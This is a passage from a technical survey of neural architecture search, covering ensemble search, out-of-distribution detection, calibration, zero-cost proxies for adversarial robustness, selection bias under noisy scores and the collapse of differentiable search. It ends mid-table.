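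The pool for CIFAR took 267 GPU-hours, even though the networks were small. Zaidi and colleagues tried to save time by using a supernet's shared weights to pick members, but the resulting ensembles were worse. *SQUAD* (2026) describes a later supernet-based method that moves a set of candidate designs towards accurate regions of the search space while a second force pushes them apart to keep them different. *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) instead uses copies of a single design and proposes a way to predict from one trained copy whether a full ensemble would beat the current one.

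*Regularized Neural Ensemblers* (2024) warns that searches like NES can overfit the validation data if they run for many rounds. Zaidi and colleagues saw no sign of this in their runs, and their results barely changed when they used only a tenth of the validation data.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Zaidi and colleagues also gave their CIFAR-10 ensembles inputs from outside the ten classes. The NES ensembles were less certain than deep ensembles about random noise, but not about photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Better confidence on corrupted images of familiar things evidently doesn't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar ones.

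*NADS* (Ardywibowo, Boluki and colleagues, 2020) searched directly for networks that detect images unlike the training data. The networks are variants of Glow, a model that assigns each image x a likelihood p(x), which is meant to be high for images like those in the training data. Likelihood alone is a poor detector, since a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images and house numbers than to faces.

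NADS therefore learns a probability for each operation at each place in the network, which gives a distribution over architectures. It looks for the distribution with the highest value of

WAIC = mean of log p(x | α) − variance of log p(x | α)

on the training images, where the mean and variance run over architectures α drawn from the distribution. WAIC stands for "widely applicable information criterion". Suppose three architectures give a familiar image log-likelihoods of −9, −10 and −11, and an unfamiliar one −6, −9 and −12. The unfamiliar image has the higher mean, −9 against −10. But its variance is 6, against 0.67, so its WAIC is −15, against −10.67, and the detector can flag it.

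The search works much like DARTS, with blended operations and shared weights, but estimates the score from four randomly drawn architectures at a time. It took less than one GPU-day. Ardywibowo and colleagues then drew five architectures and trained each from scratch. The search favoured simple early layers and more skip connections in deeper ones, and almost never chose max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

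The table shows AUROC for detectors trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image, so guessing gives 50%. Outlier Exposure is a rival method that trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of extra images.

| Unfamiliar images | Ensemble of one Glow design | Outlier Exposure | NADS |
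|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.48% | 98.20% | 97.65% |
| Textures | 97.68% | 96.7% | 99.81% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 99.59% | 95.41% | 100% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 91.55% | 96.43% | 99.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.44% | 92.93% | 91.23% |

NADS outperforms the single Glow design, the comparison that bears on architecture, on all five datasets. The largest gain is on CIFAR-100, whose images look most like those of CIFAR-10. With NADS, a cut-off that correctly classifies 95% of the images from one of these two datasets still misclassifies 36% of those from the other, compared with 65% for the single design and 27% for Outlier Exposure, which has the advantage of extra data.

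The improvement of up to 57% in accuracy that Ardywibowo and colleagues report is actually a fall in the false-positive rate, from 57.8% to 0.01%, when NADS separates CIFAR-100 from Places365. Image size may have made this test easy. The team resized all images to 64 pixels, which makes the 32-pixel CIFAR images smooth. If they shrank the larger Places365 photographs straight to that size, the photographs would have kept sharper detail, and NADS could have picked up the sharpness instead of the content. Of the sets in the table, NADS does worst on SVHN and CIFAR-100, which also have 32-pixel images.

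Outlier detection is a difficult search objective because its scores are noisy. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Dense Connectivity Benefit Outlier Detection?*, trained ten random designs with five seeds each and found that detection AUROC varied far more between seeds than accuracy did. They also trained a model to predict a design's results from its description. The predicted ranking of designs agreed well with the true ranking for accuracy (τ = 0.77) but much less well for AUROC (τ = 0.44).

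To reduce the noise, every candidate was trained to imitate an ensemble of the best detectors found so far, which raised τ to 0.72. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the final network reached an AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 88.3% for random search and 88.1% for the same search without imitation.

The final network was also trained by imitation, so its lead may come from its training rather than its design. The reverse test, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, supports this. All the ordinarily trained designs, searched or handmade, scored between 74.1% and 77.1%, while the network trained by imitation scored 89.2%. Fu and colleagues could separate the two effects by training the random-search design by imitation too.

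### Calibration across a whole search space

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured the calibration of 117,702 trained networks. These came from 39,234 designs, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 120-class version of ImageNet with images 16 pixels wide. The designs comprise the 6,466 distinct cells of NAS-Bench-201 and 32,768 networks that share one cell and differ in the width of their layers.

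A design's calibration did not carry over well between datasets. The ECE ranking on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the ranking on CIFAR-100 and none with the ranking on the small ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and the small ImageNet was negative. For example, making a network wider raised its ECE on the small ImageNet from about 3% to 8% but had only a modest effect on CIFAR-10.

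Among designs with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were also better calibrated, so a search for accuracy also improves calibration somewhat. The pattern disappeared when all designs were included. It can also fail for strong networks. *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks* (2025) reports a vision transformer that was more accurate than BiT on CIFAR-100 but had an ECE of 28.92%, far worse than BiT's.

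Searching for calibration directly gained little. Tao and colleagues ranked candidates by

score = (1 + β) × A × (1 − ECE) / (β × A + 1 − ECE)

where A is accuracy and a larger β gives more weight to calibration. With β = 3, an evolutionary search lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.20% to 3.90% compared with a search for accuracy, and accuracy fell from 93.91% to 93.62%. Random search did not improve ECE at all.

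Most of the calibration measures ranked the designs similarly, so the choice among them makes little difference. The exception was a measure that computes the error for each class separately and puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. On the small ImageNet, its ranking was negatively correlated with those of the widely used measures.

The number of bins can matter a great deal, though. After a standard correction for overconfidence, ECE was about five times as high with 500 bins, and the ranking of designs was almost unrelated to the ranking with 100 bins. Noise probably explains this. The CIFAR-10 test set had 8,000 images, so 500 bins held an average of 16 each. In a bin of 16 images, a perfectly calibrated network with 80% confidence would show a gap of about 8 points by chance, and ECE adds up the sizes of such gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

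### Does a simple correction remove the advantage?

That correction, called temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a number T before the softmax turns them into probabilities. For two labels with scores of 3 and 0, the confidence is 95% when T = 1 and 82% when T = 2. The same label still has the higher score, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling only requires fitting T on validation data, which takes far less computation than an architecture search.

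Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the designs' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling. Noise may explain part of this, since the rankings after scaling depend heavily on the number of bins. Either way, a design chosen for its raw ECE is unlikely to still rank best after scaling, and the search's gain of 0.3 points hardly justifies the effort.

*Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) found that temperature scaling and ensembling can reverse the ranking of models, and recommends choosing models by their results after these methods are applied. An architecture search could do this with little extra compute by fitting the temperature T for every candidate before scoring it.

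A temperature fitted on familiar data may be wrong after a shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. For single networks, they improved calibration under shift by fitting the correction on the validation images plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. On several tasks, this worsened calibration on data like the training data.

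Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, regardless of the correction method. The best-calibrated ensembles applied ordinary temperature scaling, without the textures, to each member before averaging. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models did even better, and a check on model size suggested that pretraining was the reason.

The benefit of an ensemble thus seems to remain after correction, while a single searched design's advantage in raw calibration mostly disappears. But Roschewitz and colleagues drew their ensemble members at random from a pool of trained networks, without a search. Measuring what NES adds to calibration would require comparing its ensembles with random mixtures of designs after correcting both. The evidence that NES lowers classification error is more secure, because applying one temperature to a finished ensemble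 doesn't change its answers.

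## Can a cheap score replace training every candidate?

A search for robust architectures has to attack each candidate during both training and testing. With k attack steps per batch, adversarial training requires about k + 1 times as much gradient computation as ordinary training.

Suppose a search covers 300 candidates on CIFAR-10 and ordinary training takes an hour per network. Training on 50,000 images for 120 epochs computes 6 million gradients in that hour, one per image per epoch. At the default settings that Jung and colleagues used, APGD takes 100 steps per image, or 1 million gradients for the 10,000 test images. Square makes up to 5,000 queries per image, or up to 50 million in total. A query takes about a third as much computation as a gradient because it only runs the network forwards.

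| Step | One candidate | 300 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 hour | 12.5 GPU-days |
| Adversarial training, 7 steps | 8 hours | 100 GPU-days |
| Test with APGD | 10 minutes | 2 GPU-days |
| Test with Square | up to 2.8 hours | up to 35 GPU-days |

Square can use much less compute than this, since it can stop working on an image once it has fooled the network. Training may use more. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, say adversarial training takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, which would raise the 100 GPU-days to at least 125.

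Researchers have tried to avoid this cost by letting all candidates share one training run, or by scoring them before any training.

### When shared weights rank candidates correctly

A supernet replaces 300 training runs with one, but adversarial training makes even that one slow. In *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023) measured about 3.2 days for the RobNet search on a single graphics processor. That was 33 times as long as the PC-DARTS search, which uses clean images.

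Shared weights are most likely to rank candidates correctly when the candidates differ a lot. For example, a cell with most of its edges deleted will do badly with any weights. Similar designs are harder to rank because each shared weight is a compromise among all the candidates that use it, and that compromise may suit one design better than another.

Feng and colleagues compared the two shortcuts. They adversarially trained a supernet for the DARTS space, used its shared weights to pick the best candidate, and trained that candidate from scratch. Training the supernet and picking the candidate took 8.5 GPU-days, and the final network scored 50.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A design picked with a zero-cost proxy in 0.017 GPU-days scored 52.0%. The difference could be chance, since they compared only one network from each method, but the supernet showed no advantage for the extra compute.

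The ranking problem largely disappears if the chosen network keeps its shared weights, because the search then tests the same network that people will use. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, trained one large network from which users can extract smaller ones, called students, to fit different devices. In the ResNet version, each of five stages has two, three or four layers, and each layer has three possible widths and three possible sizes for its middle part. That gives (9² + 9³ + 9⁴)⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ possible students.

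The largest network trains first, on attacked images, and then serves as the teacher T. Each student S learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising

(1 − a) × KL(S(x), T(x)) + a × KL(S(x + δ), T(x))

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and a sets the weight of the attacked image x + δ.

This failed when the team trained randomly chosen students of all sizes from the start. Even the most accurate student was about 13 points less accurate than a separately trained ResNet-50. ProARD therefore adds smaller students gradually. It varies only the widths for 120 epochs, then widths and depths for another 120, and finally all three properties. Compared with random choice, this schedule raised the best clean accuracy by 13 points and the best robust accuracy by 14, so the quality of shared weights depends heavily on the order in which candidates train.

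To choose among the students, Mousavi and colleagues tested 2,000 of them and trained a small network to predict the results of others. Its predictions of robust accuracy were typically off by 0.7 points, so it can't reliably rank two students less than a point apart. On CIFAR-10, the selected ResNet student reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% under PGD, compared with 86.0% and 52.6% for a ResNet-50 that learned from a teacher separately. On CIFAR-100, it had higher clean accuracy (60.1% against 55.3%) but slightly lower accuracy under PGD (25.9% against 26.5%). The tests used only FGSM and PGD, so they may overestimate robustness.

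The reported saving is 60-fold for 50 devices. Sharing alone can't explain this, because the saving would be only 50-fold even if training all of ProARD took no more compute than training one separate student, and ProARD trains for 660 epochs in total. The comparison may count the training of a large teacher again for every device. One shared run should still take far less compute than 50 separate ones.

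### Scoring the slope and curvature

Zero-cost proxies skip the training. The Jacobian score estimates how much a small change ε to an image x would alter a network's outputs. To a first approximation,

f_c(x + ε) − f_c(x) ≈ sum over d of J_cd × ε_d

where f_c is output c, ε_d is the change to pixel value d, and J_cd is the rate at which that pixel value changes that output. If the change has length r and a random direction among D pixel values, then

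average of ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² ≈ (r² / D) × ‖J‖²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the J_cd. The score is ‖J‖, known as the Frobenius norm, and a lower value should mean a more stable network.

But attackers look for the direction that shifts the outputs most, not a random one. Take two networks with two inputs and two outputs, where each input affects only one output. In the first, the outputs change at rates of 3 and 1 as their inputs change, and in the second, both rates are √5. Both networks have ‖J‖² = 10, so they get the same robustness score. Yet an input change of length 0.1 can shift the outputs of the first by 0.30 and those of the second by only 0.22.

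The Hessian score is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix H that AdvRush penalises. Moving a distance r in the most sharply curved direction adds about ½λ_max r² to the loss, on top of the effect of the slope. This predicts the harm from an attack best when the most sharply curved direction is also the direction of the gradient. Feng and colleagues cite measurements of this alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. The theory therefore fits adversarially trained networks better than others, but a proxy has to work on untrained networks.

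Jung and colleagues computed both scores for every distinct design in NAS-Bench-201, with random weights and with trained ones. The scores tracked accuracy under FGSM and under small perturbations from other attacks, but stopped tracking it as the perturbations grew, especially under APGD. This may be partly because the approximations hold only close to the original image, and partly because nearly all ordinarily trained networks fail under strong attacks, which leaves little difference in accuracy to predict.

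Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested 15 proxies on the same data, including these two, the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations. They predicted accuracy from the proxies with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives R² on CIFAR-10 for designs that were not used to train the forest, with attacks at ε = 1/255.

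| Accuracy to predict | Most important single proxy | All 15 proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| FGSM | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| PGD | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| APGD | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Square | 0.16 | 0.75 |

A negative R² means the prediction is worse than guessing the average for every design. So one proxy is enough to predict clean accuracy well, but predicting robustness takes many proxies.

However, the forest behind this combination learned from 80% of the designs, or about 5,170 networks that had already been trained and attacked. To be useful in a search, it would have to work after learning from a few dozen.

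### CRoZe

Ha and colleagues designed CRoZe to predict robustness to both attacks and corruptions. It needs one batch of images and works in five steps:

1. Give the network random weights, then make a copy in which each layer's weights move a set distance in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Use FGSM on the copy to turn the clean images into attacked ones.
3. Run the clean images through the original and the attacked images through the copy. For each layer m, compute Z_m = 1 + cos(features of the original, features of the copy).
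4. Train each network for one step on its own images. Compute P_m = 1 + cos(new weights of the original, new weights of the copy) and G_m = |cos(gradient of the original, gradient of the copy)|.
5. Add up Z_m × P_m × G_m over all layers.

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated, so a high score means the attack and the altered weights have little effect.

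CRoZe may partly measure a network's size, because each layer can raise the score by up to 4 points. A network with 10 layers in perfect agreement scores 40, while one with 20 layers and a cosine of 0.9 throughout scores about 65.

The table compares it with parameter count on NAS-Bench-201 and CIFAR-10, using Spearman's coefficient. The adversarially trained networks are a random sample of 500.

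| Accuracy to predict | CRoZe | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary training, FGSM at 8/255 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary training, noise | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary training, blur | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 0.46 | 0.38 |

CRoZe is ahead in every row, though never by much, and neither score is much use for noise or blur.

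Ha and colleagues then used CRoZe to choose among 5,000 candidates from the DARTS space. After ordinary training, the chosen networks averaged 20.5% accuracy under FGSM, against 14.9% for AdvRush. After adversarial training, CRoZe's network did worse than its rivals under AutoAttack, scoring 48.1% against 51.9% for AdvRush and 52.4% for DrNAS, which searches for clean accuracy. CRoZe's network has the highest average over five attacks, but only because of the Carlini–Wagner attack, under which it scored 19.1% and AdvRush's scored 6.7%.

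### A score based on an upper limit

CRoZe has to attack the untrained network once. Feng and colleagues wanted a proxy that needs no attacks and has a theoretical basis. Their starting point is a result about extremely wide networks, which uses the neural tangent kernel K:

loss on attacked images after training time t ≤ exp(−λ̂t) × (loss on attacked images before training)

Here λ̂ is the smallest eigenvalue of K for attacked images. Since both factors on the right would require attacks, the proxy makes three substitutions. It replaces the loss before training with an estimate of curvature like AdvRush's, −λ̂ with λ (the smallest eigenvalue for clean images), and λ with the mean of all the entries in K. The result, with a minus sign so that higher is better, is

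score = −exp(t × mean of K) × ‖(∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)) / h‖²

where z is the direction of an FGSM step and h its length.

Replacing −λ̂ with λ fails for weak attacks. As an attack gets weaker, the attacked images approach the clean ones, so λ̂ approaches λ and cannot be its opposite. The argument for the replacement is that clean accuracy and robustness conflict, but this conflict is also hard to see when comparing designs. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the designs that were most accurate after ordinary training also tended to be the most robust after adversarial training.

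The last substitution may cancel this error. In a kernel for two images with 1s on its diagonal, raising the other two entries from 0 to 0.9 raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.95 but lowers the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 0.1. If the mean often moves opposite to the eigenvalue it replaces, the final formula has the right sign. The score may still be useful, but the theory doesn't explain why.

Its practical record is better. On 223 adversarially trained networks from the DARTS space, the score had a τ of 0.33 with robust accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the best rival proxy. The mean of K alone had a τ of −0.29, so reversing its sign would give 0.29, most of the full formula's 0.33. The comparison does not include the number of parameters.

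Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random designs and adversarially trained the one with the highest score. That network reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.6% for both RACL and RobNet-free. The search took about 25 minutes, more than 20 times faster than searches that train a supernet, although the final network still needed full adversarial training.

These results come from a single run. The network scored 52.8% under 20 steps of PGD, but in a separate experiment the average over two runs was 52.0%, slightly below RACL's 52.2%. The proxy therefore seems to match the earlier searches with a small fraction of the computation, but it doesn't clearly beat them.

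Even a τ of 0.33 is useful when scoring a candidate takes seconds. If scores and robust accuracies are jointly normal, the top scorer among 1,000 designs should have a robust accuracy about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Matching that without a proxy would require adversarially training about a dozen random designs and keeping the best. At 8 hours each, that would take 4 GPU-days.

### TRNAS

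*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a proxy called R-Score, which also uses only a network's initial weights. It combines the consistency of the network's features with "linear activation capability", a measure of how sensitive the network is to small local changes. An evolutionary search, which takes about 0.02 GPU-days, then looks for compact designs with high scores.

The supplement to *TRNAS* reports 20 repeated searches, far more than the other two proxies had. The networks found averaged 85.9% clean accuracy and 53.0% (standard deviation 0.4 points) under 20 steps of PGD. This last average is slightly higher than the best published result for either CRoZe or Feng and colleagues' proxy. Those results come from the original papers, so differences in training could account for the gap.

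*TRNAS* also compares the proxies on the adversarially trained designs of Wu and colleagues. At ε = 8/255, the design found by R-Score had 48.1% accuracy under PGD, equal to the best in the space. The design found by Feng and colleagues' proxy had 47.0%, the same as the one found by a random search that looks up the clean accuracy of 150 trained designs. The figure for CRoZe's design is 42.7%, but this may be a misprint, because the design scored 51.4% under FGSM, and another method's design with 51.3% under FGSM scored 46.7% under PGD.

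Claims about speed also need care. Feng and colleagues list 0.017 GPU-days for their own search and 0.2 for CRoZe's, but the CRoZe search scored five times as many candidates. On the same machine, Yang and colleagues measured 2.0 seconds per network for CRoZe, 2.4 for R-Score and 4.7 for Feng and colleagues' proxy. All three times are negligible next to hours of training, so accuracy is a better reason to choose between the methods.

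### Proxies under distribution shift

Ho and colleagues tested whether such scores also predict accuracy on shifted images, using the 3,000 vision transformers of OoD-ViT-NAS. They included DSS and AutoProx-A, two proxies designed to predict transformers' accuracy on unshifted images. FLOPs are the number of arithmetic operations needed to process an image. The table gives the average τ over all test sets and supernets, with the spread after ±.

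| Score | τ with ID accuracy | τ with OoD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.461 ± 0.332 | 0.360 ± 0.232 |
| FLOPs | 0.471 ± 0.339 | 0.354 ± 0.233 |
| DSS | 0.417 ± 0.346 | 0.342 ± 0.237 |
| AutoProx-A | 0.402 ± 0.383 | 0.330 ± 0.238 |
| CRoZe | 0.382 ± 0.305 | 0.295 ± 0.222 |
| Jacobian | 0.105 ± 0.151 | 0.084 ± 0.123 |

Ranking candidates by parameter count works better than every dedicated proxy. Its τ of 0.360 means that, ignoring ties, it orders 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 65% for CRoZe and 54% for the Jacobian score.

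The lead over DSS is only 0.018, and the spreads are more than ten times as large, so the order of the top few scores could easily change with other test sets. Much of the spread probably comes from the tests themselves, since all the proxies failed on ImageNet-D, the set of AI-generated pictures. Comparing two scores test by test would be more informative than comparing their averages. None of the elaborate proxies in the table clearly improves on a number that anyone can read off the design.

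CRoZe and the Jacobian score were at a disadvantage here because they were designed for attacks on convolutional networks. The accuracies also come from weights shared in a supernet, so a proxy that correctly predicted the results of separate training would score lower wherever the supernet ranks the designs differently.

### Does a proxy add anything beyond size?

A proxy could have a high correlation with robustness just because large networks are more robust and get higher scores. A partial correlation removes the part that size explains. Calculating it requires the correlation between the proxy and size, which these studies don't report, but sometimes a lower limit is enough. If the proxy's correlation with robustness, a, is higher than that of size, b, then the partial correlation is at least

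√((a² − b²) / (1 − b²))

however closely the proxy follows size. For CRoZe and AutoAttack, a = 0.458 and b = 0.375, which gives at least 0.28. CRoZe therefore did contain information beyond the number of parameters in that sample. For blur, the limit is only 0.06, so CRoZe may add almost nothing there.

However, parameter count is easy to beat on NAS-Bench-201, because it can take only 28 values there, one for each possible combination of 3×3 and 1×1 convolution counts, and it can't rank designs with the same value. On the vision transformers, parameter count has a higher correlation than DSS, so the formula gives no lower limit. DSS would add nothing to parameter count if the two had a correlation of 0.95.

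Searches in the DARTS space offer some evidence from networks of nearly equal size. The TRNAS networks average 3.4 million parameters and 53.0% accuracy under PGD. P-DARTS, a search for clean accuracy, found a network of the same size that scored 51.3% in Feng and colleagues' tests. R-Score may explain the 1.7-point difference, but the networks come from different papers and may not have been trained identically.

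A better test would use the 408 NAS-Bench-201 designs that have the same number of parameters but differ widely in accuracy under attack. Wu and colleagues' benchmark includes results for them after adversarial training. Parameter count can't distinguish these designs, so any proxy that ranked them correctly would be measuring something other than size.

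## Why can a search fail even with the right robustness objective?

A search can return a poor network even if it scores candidates on exactly the right property, such as accuracy under the attacks the network will face. Every score contains some luck, so the candidate with the highest score is usually worse than its score suggests. Some searches also drift towards bad designs while their scores keep improving.

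### The luckiest of 300 candidates

A search might train and test 300 candidates once each when all of them have a true robust accuracy of 50%. If chance gives their scores a standard deviation of one point, the winner will score about 52.9%, because the highest of 300 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. The apparent gain of 2.9 points comes from chance, and any other candidate would have done just as well.

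Usually some candidates really are better. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of e, then on average

winner's apparent lead over the average candidate = κ × √(s² + e²)

winner's true lead = κ × s² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is 2.9 for 300 candidates. With s = e = 1, the winner seems 4.1 points better than average but is only about 2 points better. With s = 0.5, it seems 3.2 points better and is really 0.6 points better.

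*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies a model of this kind to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. When the loop reused the same 16 test questions in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Robustness scores can be much noisier than ordinary accuracy. If scores varied as much as D'Amour and colleagues measured among identical ResNet-50s, the highest-scoring of 300 equally good candidates would score 0.3 points too high on ordinary images and 7 points too high on pixelated ones.

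Cawley and Talbot (2010) show in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias. A low-variance measure of a slightly different property can therefore select better networks than a noisy measure of the right one. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, for example, clean accuracy after ordinary training predicted resistance to PGD after adversarial training far better than PGD accuracy did.

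### Fresh images and fresh training runs

A network can score well by chance, either because the validation images happened to suit it or because its training run happened to go well. Testing it on new images reveals whether the images were the reason. The effect of a lucky training run stays in the weights, so anyone who uses that trained network keeps the benefit. Someone who trains the same design again will not, so a claim about the design needs new training runs.

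Training every candidate four times would halve the noise and cut the false gain from 2.9 points to 1.4, but it would take 1,200 training runs. An alternative that takes only 350 runs is to train all 300 once, retrain the top ten with five new seeds each, and choose the best new average. Even then, the best of ten equally good finalists would appear about 0.7 points better than it is, so the published figure should come from another set of runs.

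*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) shows how much such a check can change the results of a search for reward functions, which tell a learning agent what to aim for. During the search, with three seeds per task, the best candidate from an evolutionary method scored 0.707 and the best from random search scored 0.610. With ten fresh seeds per task, the best random-search finalist led the best evolutionary finalist by 0.632 to 0.596. All three random-search finalists improved, which selection noise does not explain, so the new seeds may also have differed in difficulty.

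The 2.9-point example assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Candidates tested on the same images share some of their luck, and shared luck doesn't affect which one wins. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this with Orcetra, their tool for choosing models for tabular data. A formula that ignored the sharing predicted that choosing on the test data would inflate accuracy by up to 1.30 points. The measured inflation was 0.27 points, although they compared the winner with an already well-chosen model instead of an average one. Sharing test images does not cancel luck in training.

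Selection noise can even make a long search worse than a short one. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven collections of searches, mostly over training settings. They define overtuning as how much worse the final choice does on test data than an earlier choice from the same search. Among searches that found a real improvement at some point, about 60% had no overtuning, but about 10% ended with a choice worse than their starting point. More data reduced overtuning, as did repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over several splits of the data into training and validation parts.

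Zero-cost proxies are noisy too, because they depend on random weights and a random batch of images. *Variation Matters* (2025) scores each design ten times and compares designs with a statistical test instead of by average score. In random searches over ten designs, this raised final accuracy by 0.2 to 0.35 points for three proxies. Each gain is less than two standard errors, so the evidence is weak.

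### How differentiable search collapses

DARTS can fail in a way that more data or more seeds would not fix. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran it on four reduced versions of its usual search space. In one version, each edge could carry only a 3×3 separable convolution or a skip connection, and DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere. In another, the alternative to the convolution was an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose it for five of eight operations.

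They also trained all 81 designs in a tiny search space to find the best one. DARTS came close to it, then moved to worse designs from around epoch 40. The search was still doing well on its own objective, the supernet's validation error, but a low error for the blended supernet did not mean that the design extracted from it would be good.

In *DARTS-*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) attribute the collapse to an unfair advantage for skip connections. A skip connection makes a deep supernet easier to train from the start, whereas a convolution is useful only after its weights have been trained somewhat. They also found that skip connections could become dominant even from a weak position. The results in *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) fit this explanation, because DARTS chose even more skip connections when the supernet was deeper, up to 16 out of 16.

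A robustness penalty could make the collapse worse. Penalising sensitivity to the input, as RACL does, tends to favour "zeroize" and skip connections over convolutions, and DARTS already overuses skip connections. This may not happen in every search space, but it is a reason to check how many skip connections there are in an architecture found with such a penalty.

### From a blend to one operation

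When DARTS ends, it rounds each blend to a single operation. Let d be the change in the architecture numbers α caused by rounding, and let H be the Hessian of the validation loss with respect to α. This is curvature in the space of designs, unlike the curvature that AdvRush penalises, which concerns changes to the input. Near a minimum,

increase in loss ≈ ½ dᵀHd ≤ ½ λ_max ‖d‖²

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. If d has length 1, rounding adds at most 0.05 to the loss when λ_max is 0.1, but up to 0.5 when λ_max is 1. The approximation is rough, since rounding can raise an operation's share from 40% to 100%.

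Zela and colleagues found that rounding never caused a large drop in accuracy when curvature was low. Across 24 designs from one search space, λ_max had a correlation of 0.867 with the final network's test error. But DARTS retrains that network from scratch, so a loss of accuracy with the old weights can't by itself explain a bad final result. High curvature may instead be a symptom of the drift towards skip connections. In *DARTS without a Validation Set*, a version of the search with a different objective had both low curvature and few skip connections, but this doesn't show which causes the other.

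### Ways to prevent the collapse

Zela and colleagues propose three remedies. Early stopping tracks λ_max, averaged over several epochs. If it rises by more than a third within five epochs, the search ends and returns the design from before the rise. Adaptive regularisation goes back to the same point but continues the search with stronger regularisation. RobustDARTS runs four searches with different strengths of regularisation, briefly retrains the resulting designs, and keeps the one with the best validation result. "Robust" here means the search works reliably, not that the network resists attacks or shifts.

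The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10. Every method had four searches, and the random search used shared weights to score its candidates.

| Search space | Random search | DARTS | Early stopping | Adaptive regularisation | RobustDARTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: two preselected operations per edge | 3.23% | 3.84% | 3.01% | 3.10% | 2.78% |
| S2: convolution or skip | 3.66% | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.35% | 3.31% |
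| S3: convolution, skip or "zeroize" | 2.95% | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.59% | 2.51% |
| S4: convolution or noise | 8.07% | 7.20% | 3.71% | 4.84% | 3.56% |

All three remedies beat DARTS and random search in every row. But on CIFAR-100, random search beat all three in S1 and S2. In the full DARTS space, RobustDARTS made no difference on CIFAR-10, the dataset DARTS had been tuned for, but lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.6% to 18.0%.

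Later methods deal with skip connections directly. Chu and colleagues add an extra skip connection beside each blend, which helps train the supernet whichever operation wins. According to the survey *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), P-DARTS randomly switches off skip connections during the search, often at first and less often later. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) reports that test error closely followed the share of skip connections across five runs. Removing them from the search and adding them back afterwards made the results steadier.

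The problem persists in recent work. *MIDAS* (2026) ran DARTS for 100 epochs and again got a cell full of skip connections, while its own method, which makes α depend on the input, stayed stable. *DASH* (2026), which chooses between two kinds of attention for each layer of a language model, freezes the weights and adjusts only α. In pilot runs, updating both together brought no consistent improvement.

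### A design and its training recipe

A search that works properly can still pick the wrong design if it uses the wrong training recipe. Take two designs with these robust accuracies:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 50% | 46% |
| Design B | 48% | 53% |

A search with recipe 1 picks A. Tuning the recipe for A afterwards doesn't help, because A already performs best with recipe 1, and nobody discovers that B can reach 53% with a different recipe. NERO-Net may be a real example of this problem. It beat NSGA-Net under FGSM after ordinary training and lost to it under AutoAttack after adversarial training, although the attack changed along with the recipe.

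The settings used during the search matter as well, and the supernet's own score can be a bad guide to them. Zela and colleagues searched for networks that estimate depth from pairs of photographs, and varied how strongly they altered the training images. The measure of error is the average distance between the predicted and true positions of matching points:

| Strength of alterations | Supernet's validation error | Final network's test error |
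|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.49 | 3.83 |
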